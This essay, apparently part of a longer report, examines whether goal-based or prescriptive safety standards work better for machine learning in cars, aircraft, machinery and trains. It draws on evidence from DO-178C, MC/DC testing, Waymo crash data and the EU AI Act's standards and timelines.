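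Food poisoning is common enough that changes in its rate can be measured. Surveillance by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed that *Salmonella* infections fell by 15%, *Campylobacter* infections by 27% and *Listeria* infections by 35% between 1996 and 2001. The plans probably contributed to these declines, but people also catch *Salmonella* from eggs and vegetables, and restaurant chains were demanding more testing from their suppliers in the same years.

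Under the 1996 rule, a plant also failed if more than 12 of 51 chicken carcasses tested positive for *Salmonella*. Because the government introduced this measurable limit together with a planning duty, national illness figures can't separate their effects. The rule applied to large plants from 1998 and to the smallest from 2000. Comparing illnesses linked to each group could have helped show whether the rule worked, but doctors treating food poisoning rarely know which plant the chicken came from.

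### When each kind of rule is likely to work

The Transportation Research Board found that claims about the advantages of different kinds of rules are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research into when each one works is lacking. Its own advice therefore rests partly on interviews and on case studies of pipelines and offshore oil in four countries. It sets out conditions under which each design makes sense:

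| What the rule requires | Suitable conditions | What the regulator needs | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific measure | A well-understood hazard, similar firms and a measure known to work | Inspectors with a checklist, and a way to update the rule | Few specialists |
| A specific result | A measurable result with a known link to the harm | Reliable data and protection against manipulation | The ability to choose and test a method |
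| Management of the whole risk | Complex hazards that differ from site to site | Experts who can judge a plan and check that the firm follows it | The ability to analyse risks and keep doing so |
| Avoidance of the final harm | Harm that is visible and traceable to a firm | The ability to prove fault and value the damage | Enough money or insurance to pay |

The rules in the third row, which include safety cases, demand the most of both regulators and firms. British and Norwegian offshore regulators employ many technical experts to examine an operator's plan before work starts. The American pipeline regulator has fewer experts and inspects plans after they are in use. The American offshore regulator relies on outside auditors, who must check an operator's system within two years and every three years after that. According to the study, this kind of rule may work less well than hoped if either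 the regulator or the firms lack the necessary skills.

Some firms respond to regulation in ways that don't make work safer. Offshore workers use the term "pencil-whipping" for extensive documents that have little to do with what people do on the platform. A study of risk management plans for hazardous chemicals found that some small firms stored chemicals elsewhere to stay below the legal threshold. Some of that storage was unsafe, and in those cases the rule increased the risk it was supposed to reduce.

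Regulators have drawn opposite lessons from such experience. At the time of the study, the American pipeline regulator was adding detail to its planning rules because operators found them ambiguous. The British and Norwegian regulators kept detail to a minimum because they thought more detail would lead operators to take less responsibility for safety. Both positions are plausible, but the study includes no outcome data to show which is better.

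Even a sound study of a planning rule may underestimate or overestimate its effect. Most offshore drilling contractors work in several countries, so a firm that already had a safety management system for British waters might change nothing when the United States required one. The new rule would then seem useless, even if the older one had worked. Regulators may also enforce a rule differently from how it is written. New Zealand's railways had fewer deaths after a goal-based law, but the regulator had been applying it much like a checklist.

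### The record of aircraft software

Civil aviation is the best example in favor of detailed software standards. Airliners have depended on software for decades, and developers have written most of it under successive versions of DO-178. Safety engineers often point out that no fatal airliner crash is known to have happened because certified software failed to meet its requirements.

This record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software accident. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software behaved as specified, so the crashes count against the record only if the standards that applied to the aircraft were also supposed to keep dangerous software out of service. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 off Western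 Australia pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people on board. Australian investigators found that its flight control computers could not handle a particular pattern of false readings from a faulty unit. The weakness was again in the design, which DO-178 checks less well than the code.

The standard's contribution is hard to isolate because every large airliner has to meet it or something equivalent, which leaves no comparison group. Airliners also have backup systems and trained pilots, and investigators publish the causes of accidents so that others can avoid them. Manufacturers have decades of experience and tend to reuse designs that have worked. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding safety engineering practice*, raise a related doubt about standards in general: a design may be safe because engineers followed the standard, or because they "cared enough to deliver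 it". Engineers who care would probably also follow the standard carefully, so a good safety record would fit either explanation.

DO-178C consists largely of objectives, and a developer can propose alternative ways of meeting them if the certification authority agrees, so the record is not purely evidence for prescription either. If DO-178C is responsible for the record, the reason could be the prescribed activities, the judgement of the people who review them, or both.

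### Evidence for individual techniques

Even if nobody can test a whole standard, researchers could test the techniques it lists, but few have. Osborne and colleagues write that the objectives, requirements and techniques in IEC 61508 come from committee members' expert judgement, not from an evaluation of data. They add that it is unknown whether following them leads directly to a safe design. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a "large inductive gap" between showing that developers followed a demanding process and showing that the software has the integrity it needs.

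One technique that researchers have studied is modified condition/decision coverage, which DO-178 requires for the most critical software, level A. Suppose a program releases the thrust reversers only if the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them. Ordinary branch coverage needs one test in which the reversers release and one in which they don't. The stricter criterion also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself:

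| Wheels turning | Weight on wheels | Reversers released |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

If a programmer had forgotten the weight condition, the first two tests would still pass, while the third would reveal the mistake.

*An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) reports that the extra tests needed to meet this criterion found important errors in the satellite's attitude control program that requirements-based tests had missed. The extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. However, *Correctness by Construction* (Amey, 2002) reports that a later analysis of software for the C-130J military transport aircraft found no significant difference in remaining errors between level A and level B code, although level A's stricter coverage criterion is one of the main differences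 between the levels. Amey's company sold a competing way of preventing errors, so he had an interest in the result.

The two findings are compatible, since the technique may find errors in one project and add little in another where the ordinary tests were already thorough. Neither study counted accidents, but they provide more evidence than we have for most entries in a technique table. Researchers could study other techniques in the same way, as they have for neuron coverage.

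### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the only safety-critical use of machine learning with enough exposure to the public for a good comparison with people. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers. It compares crashes on the company's driverless trips up to the end of January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same cities, on similar types of road and in similar types of vehicle.

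| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with another vehicle at an intersection, any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Crash with another vehicle at an intersection, airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Any crash with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |

The crash rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the eleven crash types in the study. The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were so few of them. Deaths are even rarer. At the human rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only 0.6 in 56.7 million miles, so a count of deaths over this distance is weak evidence of whether the death rate is higher or lower than the human rate.

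Waymo's researchers had an interest in a good result. But American companies must report such crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check the crash counts. Estimating the figures for human drivers takes more judgement, because people often don't report minor crashes to the police. Underreporting matters less for crashes that deploy an airbag, where the reduction is also large. Only a very large error in the human figures could explain these results away.

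There is good evidence that Waymo's service was much safer than human driving where it operated. But this evidence is about one company's cars, maps, remote staff, maintenance and choice of roads, and it doesn't show what would have happened under a different standard. Cruise had its dragging accident under the same Californian rules, so companies can have very different results under one set of rules. To measure the effect of a safety case standard such as UL 4600, researchers would need crash data from many companies, including some that adopted it on a known date and some that didn't. Only a handful of companies carry passengers without a driver, too few for such a comparison even if they all shared their data.

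Waymo reached these crash rates although no American standard specified which techniques to use for building or testing its neural networks. This weakens one argument for prescription, because it shows that a capable and well-funded company could build a safe service without detailed technical rules. Such rules might still have helped a less careful company.

### The size of the gap

Together, the studies suggest that common and measurable harms can fall for several years when regulators require firms to analyse their own risks and plan for them. The pollution study supports this fairly well, while the offshore and food studies are consistent with it but don't rule out other causes. No comparable study shows that prescriptive software standards reduce accidents, though the aviation record gives some reason to think that a demanding, strictly enforced standard doesn't harm safety and may improve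 it a lot.

Bennear had 14 states that changed their laws, thousands of factories on each side of the comparison, and an outcome that every factory reported each year. Researchers have no comparison of this kind for machine learning standards. American studies of medical device recalls come closest in scale, but they compare devices with and without clinical evidence, and every device in them went through the same regulatory system.

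The UN regulation on automated driving may eventually provide a better test, because countries can start applying it on different dates. Researchers could compare crash rates before and after each country's starting date. Regulators would need to collect the same data everywhere and begin before the rules change, which British offshore regulators had not done when safety cases were introduced.

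## What can a standard usefully require before any technique is proven?

Standards committees can't wait for researchers to compare goal-based and prescriptive standards, because companies already sell products that contain machine learning. Economists and lawyers have studied a similar choice in drafting laws. Their answer depends largely on how often the same situation recurs, but it assumes that whoever writes a detailed rule knows what it should contain.

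### When a detailed rule is worth its cost

Lawyers use "standard" for a broad command such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which is closer to what engineers call a goal. A 50 km/h limit is a rule, because officials decide what speed is allowed before anyone drives. Under the broad command, a court decides afterwards whether the speed was reasonable. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while broad commands cost more to interpret and apply. Drivers, police and courts have to interpret a broad command every time, whereas officials write a rule once.

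A rule therefore pays for itself after n uses, where

n = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving each time someone applies it

Suppose a committee spends £2 million more on a detailed test method for image recognition than it would on a general goal. If each product then costs £50,000 less to assess, the method pays for itself after 40 products. If a new type of network makes the method obsolete after 15 products, it has saved only £750,000. (These figures are invented.)

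*Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a study for the UK government, applies this reasoning to regulators. Rules suit simple situations that recur often among similar firms, while goals suit rare and varied ones. By this measure, detailed rules are easier to justify for radiology software, which American regulators have authorised hundreds of times, than for driverless regional trains.

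Like the National Academies study, Decker warns that goal-based regulation can burden small firms and that penalties imposed after the fact may not deter the largest harms, so a regulator may have to prohibit some dangerous actions in advance. Decker draws most of these conditions from theory, because few researchers have tested them.

Decker points out that the cost comparison assumes officials would settle on the same content whether they decided before or after people acted. This is reasonable for a speed limit. But a committee that prescribes a test for neural networks today may choose one that doesn't work, and developers will then repeat the mistake with each new product that follows it.

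### A model with invented numbers

A simple model can include the chance that the rule is wrong. Let the risk from a product be 1 without any effective safety technique and 0.4 with a sound one. A committee makes one technique compulsory. The technique is sound with probability q, and otherwise has no effect. The expected risk is

0.4q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 0.6q

The alternative is to let developers choose their techniques and argue for them. A share c of developers are competent, which here means that they choose a sound technique and assessors accept their case. The others write unsound cases, and assessors accept a share a of these. A refused product stays off the market and does no harm, so the expected risk is

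0.4c + a(1 − c)

| What the standard requires | Assumptions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| One technique | 30% chance that it is sound | 0.82 |
| One technique | 90% chance that it is sound | 0.46 |
| A safety argument | Half of developers competent, 90% of unsound cases accepted | 0.65 |
| A safety argument | 20% of developers competent, every case accepted | 0.88 |

When the technique has only a 30% chance of being sound, requiring an argument is better if half of developers are competent (0.65 against 0.82, where lower is better). If only 20% are competent and assessors accept everything, requiring the technique is slightly better (0.82 against 0.88). When the technique has a 90% chance of being sound, requiring it is better in both cases. The two approaches break even when that chance is about 58% in the first case and 20% in the second. A committee therefore can't choose between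 them on the technique's maturity alone.

Better assessors also reduce the risk substantially. If half of developers are competent and assessors accept only 50% of the unsound cases instead of 90%, the risk falls from 0.65 to 0.45, about the same as with a technique that is 90% likely to be sound.

However, the model leaves out the benefits of refused products. Suppose each refused product would have replaced something with a risk of 2, such as a tired human driver, and people keep using what they had. The risk is then 0.75 when assessors accept 90% of the unsound cases, and 0.95 when they accept half. Stricter assessors would make people less safe, because even a product with an unsound safety case would have been safer than what it replaced.

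The model also leaves out how errors are distributed among developers. If the compulsory technique doesn't work, the whole industry has the same weakness, whereas developers who choose their own techniques are more likely to make different mistakes. A useless requirement can also take money from better measures or make people overconfident. The model leaves out learning too, although developers who try several techniques may discover which ones work.

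It also assumes that under a compulsory technique nobody does more than the standard requires. If the competent half would use a sound technique anyway, adding the 30% technique for everyone leaves a risk of

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.61

which is a little better than the 0.65 from arguments alone. If assessors also refuse a tenth of the cases from the other half, the risk falls to about 0.57. Combining a few requirements with an argument can therefore be better than either alone, as long as the requirements don't get in the way of better techniques. Decker finds that regulators rarely use a pure version of either approach anyway.

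### Fraunhofer's replacement for the technique tables

Adler and Klaes, both at the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, propose one such combination for industrial machinery in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). They give two reasons why it would be difficult for a committee to adapt the existing approach by writing new technique tables for machine learning, with more demanding techniques at each SIL.

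The existing standards never specify how effective a software technique has to be. The failure probabilities attached to each safety integrity level (SIL) apply to random hardware faults, while the standards treat every software fault as systematic. So a committee that wants new techniques for neural networks to be as effective as the old ones are for ordinary code has no figure to aim for.

The other is that networks fail too often for the highest levels. A SIL 4 function is allowed to fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. According to Adler and Klaes, networks for common classification tasks typically misclassify between one in ten and one in 1,000 inputs, even after developers apply many of the usual measures. The best of these would still fail ten times too often for the easiest SIL 4 target. Better networks may have narrowed this gap since 2022, but they don't solve the first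 problem.

Adler and Klaes would instead have the developer argue four things. For a warehouse robot that must avoid people, they might be:

1. **Machine learning is necessary.** Ordinary software can't reasonably do the job. A light barrier is enough to stop a robot at a doorway, but not to steer it around people in an open yard.
2. **The design limits the consequences of a mistake.** For example, a separate distance sensor checks the network's output, and the robot slows down when the two disagree.
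3. **The developer has reduced dangerous failures as far as reasonably practicable.** This claim covers specification, construction, analysis and operation.
4. **The remaining failure rate meets a target.** This claim relies on testing and on data from operation.

A standard needs both the third and fourth claims, because a developer who has done everything practicable may still have a robot that hits too many people, and a developer whose robot meets the target may still have ignored a cheap improvement.

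Adler and Klaes discussed the proposal with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. Participants worried that two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same case and that suppliers would have to reveal trade secrets. Very few people know both safety engineering and data science well. A checklist can also be faster and cheaper than a case. In response, Adler and Klaes call for guidance on what a case should contain, trials of the approach and support for standards work. Until these are in place, the proposal depends heavily on the assessors, whose strictness matters so much in the model.

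### Limits and fallbacks

The first two steps of the proposal resemble rules that a standard can already contain. The rail standard EN 50716 limits where developers may use machine learning by listing it as "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards. A committee can set such a limit without knowing how to make a network reliable, but the limit can keep out machines that would make people safer, as Adler and Klaes say of the European machinery rules. A more flexible limit is to require the developer to show that ordinary software can't do the job. This avoids needless use of machine learning in a doorway sensor without ruling out a pedestrian detector, which has no conventional substitute.

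A standard can also require a fallback, a safe action the machine takes when the main system fails. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in their lane on a motorway. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that brings it to a stop.

The fallback itself may hurt someone. The Cruise taxi dragged a woman along the road because it was trying to pull over, and Adler and Klaes note that even a shutdown can be hazardous at the wrong moment. A standard can therefore require a fallback without specifying the manoeuvre, so that the developer has to argue why the chosen manoeuvre is safe in each situation. The fallback should also work without the network whose failure triggers it. If it relies on the same camera network to check whether the hard shoulder is free, fog could disable both the network and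 the fallback.

The EU treats monitoring in a similar way. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale, and originally required the Commission to write a binding template for these plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This lets providers monitor what matters for their own products, but makes plans harder to compare and weak ones harder to spot.

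### Required topics from aviation and the EU

Some standards prescribe only the topics of the argument, as UL 4600 does with its long lists of prompts. Aviation has a much shorter list. A group led by the US Federal Aviation Administration looked for the few properties that would justify approving a system, as an alternative to the 71 objectives that DO-178C sets for the most critical software. It arrived at three "overarching properties":

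- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developer has defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the system behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The software on the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw lacked the property of intent, because it correctly followed a poor definition of "on the ground". For ordinary code, the property of innocuity mostly concerns code that no requirement calls for, such as a forgotten line that releases the brakes above 200 km/h.

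These properties don't mention branches or lines of code, so they apply to neural networks without the mismatches in DO-178C. But the problems of incomplete specifications and untraceable weights remain. The properties are also so broad that two assessors could disagree about whether a system has them. A standard could reduce this disagreement by adding criteria for particular applications. For example, it might require evidence of how well the detector performs on people in wheelchairs, without prescribing how to collect that evidence.

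The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the same idea to organisations. A developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. It must also give those who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these duties and adds a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities.

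A company could fill in that checklist without changing how it makes decisions. It is still reasonable to prescribe the checklist early, because an assessor doesn't need a theory of neural networks to find out who can stop a release. The Nimrod safety case might have gone better if one person had been responsible for making sure the independent adviser had read the reports.

### Europe's legal goals and late standards

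For high-risk AI, EU law sets goals and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that developers who follow these standards are legally presumed to comply, as with medical devices. Developers can also comply in another way, but must then demonstrate it themselves. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption applies only after the Commission has checked that a standard accurately reflects the law and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

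In principle, this combines the advantages of both approaches, because a small firm can follow the standard and a firm with a better method can argue for it. But the standards are late. In October 2025, the two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, took an exceptional step to speed up the work. If a draft does well in its public enquiry, they will publish it without the usual formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Companies may therefore have to follow a text with known problems until the revision is ready.

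The first standard to support the Act appeared in July 2026. It covers quality management, or how a company organises its work (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained its legal status on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A standard on managing risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft open for comment in May.

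Quality management unsurprisingly came first, since committees have long experience telling companies how to keep records and assign tasks. But a company can follow EN 18286 and still train a poor detector.

The delays have also postponed the law's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. An earlier proposal would have tied the start to the standards being available, but *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the American law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that legislators dropped this link, so the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

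With the fixed dates, some companies may have to interpret broad requirements without a standard. But if a goal applies only once a method has been agreed on, developers have no legal duty to justify their products until then. A developer can explain why it trusts its test data even if no committee has prescribed how to collect them.

Machinery will soon be in this position. The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*), and its requirements cover control systems whose behaviour evolves by itself. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, expects the first list of harmonised standards before the end of 2026, made up mostly of standards that already support the old law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that none of the harmonised standards under the new regulation deals with AI yet, but manufacturers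 must still meet the essential safety requirements. IBF Solutions also reports that industry representatives have asked the EU to postpone some of these requirements because the standards are late.

The July amendment takes machinery out of most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. The amendment avoids two sets of rules for one robot, but a general AI standard may not cover hazards such as a robot arm that starts moving while someone is repairing it.

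The amendment also addresses the shortage of qualified assessors. Organisations that want to assess high-risk AI must specify which kinds they can handle, using separate codes for systems that process images, text or sound and for generative AI. This should make it harder for an expert in pressure vessels to approve a pedestrian detector. But for now, organisations that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them if an authority has checked some of their competences. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for the new designation.

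Another objection is that private organisations write the detail that determines much of what the law means in practice. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make this work more transparent. The Commission checks each standard before listing it, which gives some public control, but by then committee members have made most of the technical choices. Outsiders can judge a threshold much better if they know who proposed it and what evidence the committee saw.

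### Small trials before wide use

New Zealand's "leaky buildings" show the risk of letting developers choose their own methods. Decker reports that after the country replaced prescriptive building rules with goals, builders widely adopted cheap construction methods without much information on how well they would perform or last. Many of the buildings let in water, and the harm was so extensive partly because the methods spread before anyone knew whether they worked.

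A regulator can slow that spread with a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new product for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Every EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. Each company agrees a plan with the authority, and the plan can include tests in real conditions. The July amendment also lets countries allow supervised tests outside sandboxes for AI in products such as machinery, if the company agrees a plan first. Adler and Klaes recommend such experimental spaces because writing a safety case doesn't give developers the evidence it needs.

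One objection to trials is that they make the public part of the experiment. Trials are also too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose 50 delivery robots work a total of 100,000 hours in a year without injuring anyone. By the formula used for the radar processor, this shows with 95% confidence only that their injury rate is below about three per 100,000 hours. If the regulator then allows ten times as many robots for a year, they could injure up to 30 people without contradicting the trial's result.

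The regulator can use the same calculation to decide how fast the company may expand. If it wants to be fairly sure of no more than six injuries in the next stage, it should allow at most 200,000 hours, or 100 robots for a year. If that stage also passes without an injury, the combined 300,000 hours support an upper limit on the injury rate of one per 100,000 hours, and the company can run 600,000 hours in the following stage on the same terms. The fleet can triple each year as long as nobody gets hurt. This is slower than most companies would like, and it works only if the new streets resemble the old ones and the company doesn't replace the software.

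### From incident reports to new rules

Once a product is in wide use, a standard or law can require the company to report accidents. American rules already require this for automated vehicle crashes, and the AI Act has a similar requirement for serious incidents involving high-risk AI. Like a limit or a fallback, a reporting requirement is useful whichever technique a developer chooses. Officials can also check reports against hospital or police records, as Cruise's prosecution for a false report illustrates.

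Raw accident counts can mislead, because a company with a million trips will report more crashes than one with a thousand, even if its cars are safer. Companies may also interpret "incident" narrowly. A useful rule would therefore define a few events precisely, include near misses, and require companies to report hours or kilometres driven as well as accidents. Companies should also report the software version and main safety techniques they used, because researchers would need these details to learn which techniques helped.

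Such evidence can justify a new rule sooner than we might expect. In the model, take the technique with a 30% chance of being sound. Researchers test it in a study that would give a good result for 80% of sound techniques and 10% of useless ones. If the result is good, the probability that the technique is sound rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

After one good study, making the technique compulsory would leave a risk of about 0.54, down from 0.82 and now below the 0.65 for the better version of the argument approach. A bad result, like those for neuron coverage, would instead weaken the case for a rule.

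The FDA already turns some of its decisions into rules by writing special controls for new types of device. The first company has to persuade the regulator, and later companies with similar devices follow a more detailed list of requirements.

Such rules can become obsolete, and the first company may influence them in ways that disadvantage its competitors. A committee can reduce both problems by making the rule expire on a set date unless it is renewed, and by letting developers use another method if they show that it is at least as good. But an optional method can still become compulsory in practice unless the regulator occasionally approves an alternative. Decker describes how firms treat guidance as a rule, and how regulators come to accept only the familiar way of complying.

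### Refusing approval

Some developers will be unable to make an adequate case with any available technique. An assessor can refuse their products on the basis of Adler and Klaes's fourth claim, since the best a developer can reasonably do may still fall short of the target. Under a standard that required only the state of the art, the assessor would have to accept those products.

The EU made a decision of this kind in July 2026 about AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not put a system on the market that is intended to generate such material. They also may not sell one that could foreseeably and repeatedly generate it unless they have adequate safeguards.

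The law gives examples of safeguards, such as removing harmful images from the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output, but doesn't prescribe any of them. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. No authority has to approve each system in advance, so the company first judges whether its safeguards are adequate, and an authority may challenge that judgement later. This is a weaker control than allowing an assessor to refuse a system before sale, but examining every image generator in advance would be impractical.

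Refusing to approve a product is easier to defend when the harm is severe and people lose little without the product. It is much harder to defend when the product would replace something dangerous, as in the model with a risk of 2. A company that is refused may also move to a country with a more lenient regulator. An assessor should therefore compare the product with what people will use instead, and consider approving it for narrower conditions. For example, a regulator worried about the gaps in the safe.trAIn argument could refuse to let the train run without a driver at 120 km/h, but allow it at 40 km/h on a fenced track, where it can stop much sooner and is less likely to encounter anyone.
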